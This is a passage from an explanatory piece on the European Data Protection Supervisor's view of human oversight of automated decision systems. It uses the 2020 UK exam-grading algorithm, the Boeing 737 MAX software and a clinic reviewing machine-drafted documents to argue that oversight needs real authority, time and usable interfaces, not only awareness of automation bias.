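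| Supervisors have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change how an algorithm set British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the aircraft's nose down |

Some of these problems need very different remedies from over-trust. A warning about automation bias would not have given the exam advisers any power. The EDPS attributes the Boeing crashes partly to over-reliance on automation, but by its own account the pilots distrusted the software and had too little information and training to deal with it, so more scepticism would not have solved the problem.

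The EDPS also notes that people can handle unexpected situations only if they have enough time to react and an interface that helps them intervene. These conditions relate more directly to workload than a duty to be aware of bias does.

The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. A clinic whose doctors sent nearly all of the system's drafts unchanged would then have to ask whether the drafts were safe enough to send without a doctor's review. If they were not, the clinic would need evidence that its doctors caught the dangerous ones, and a record of their approvals would not be enough.
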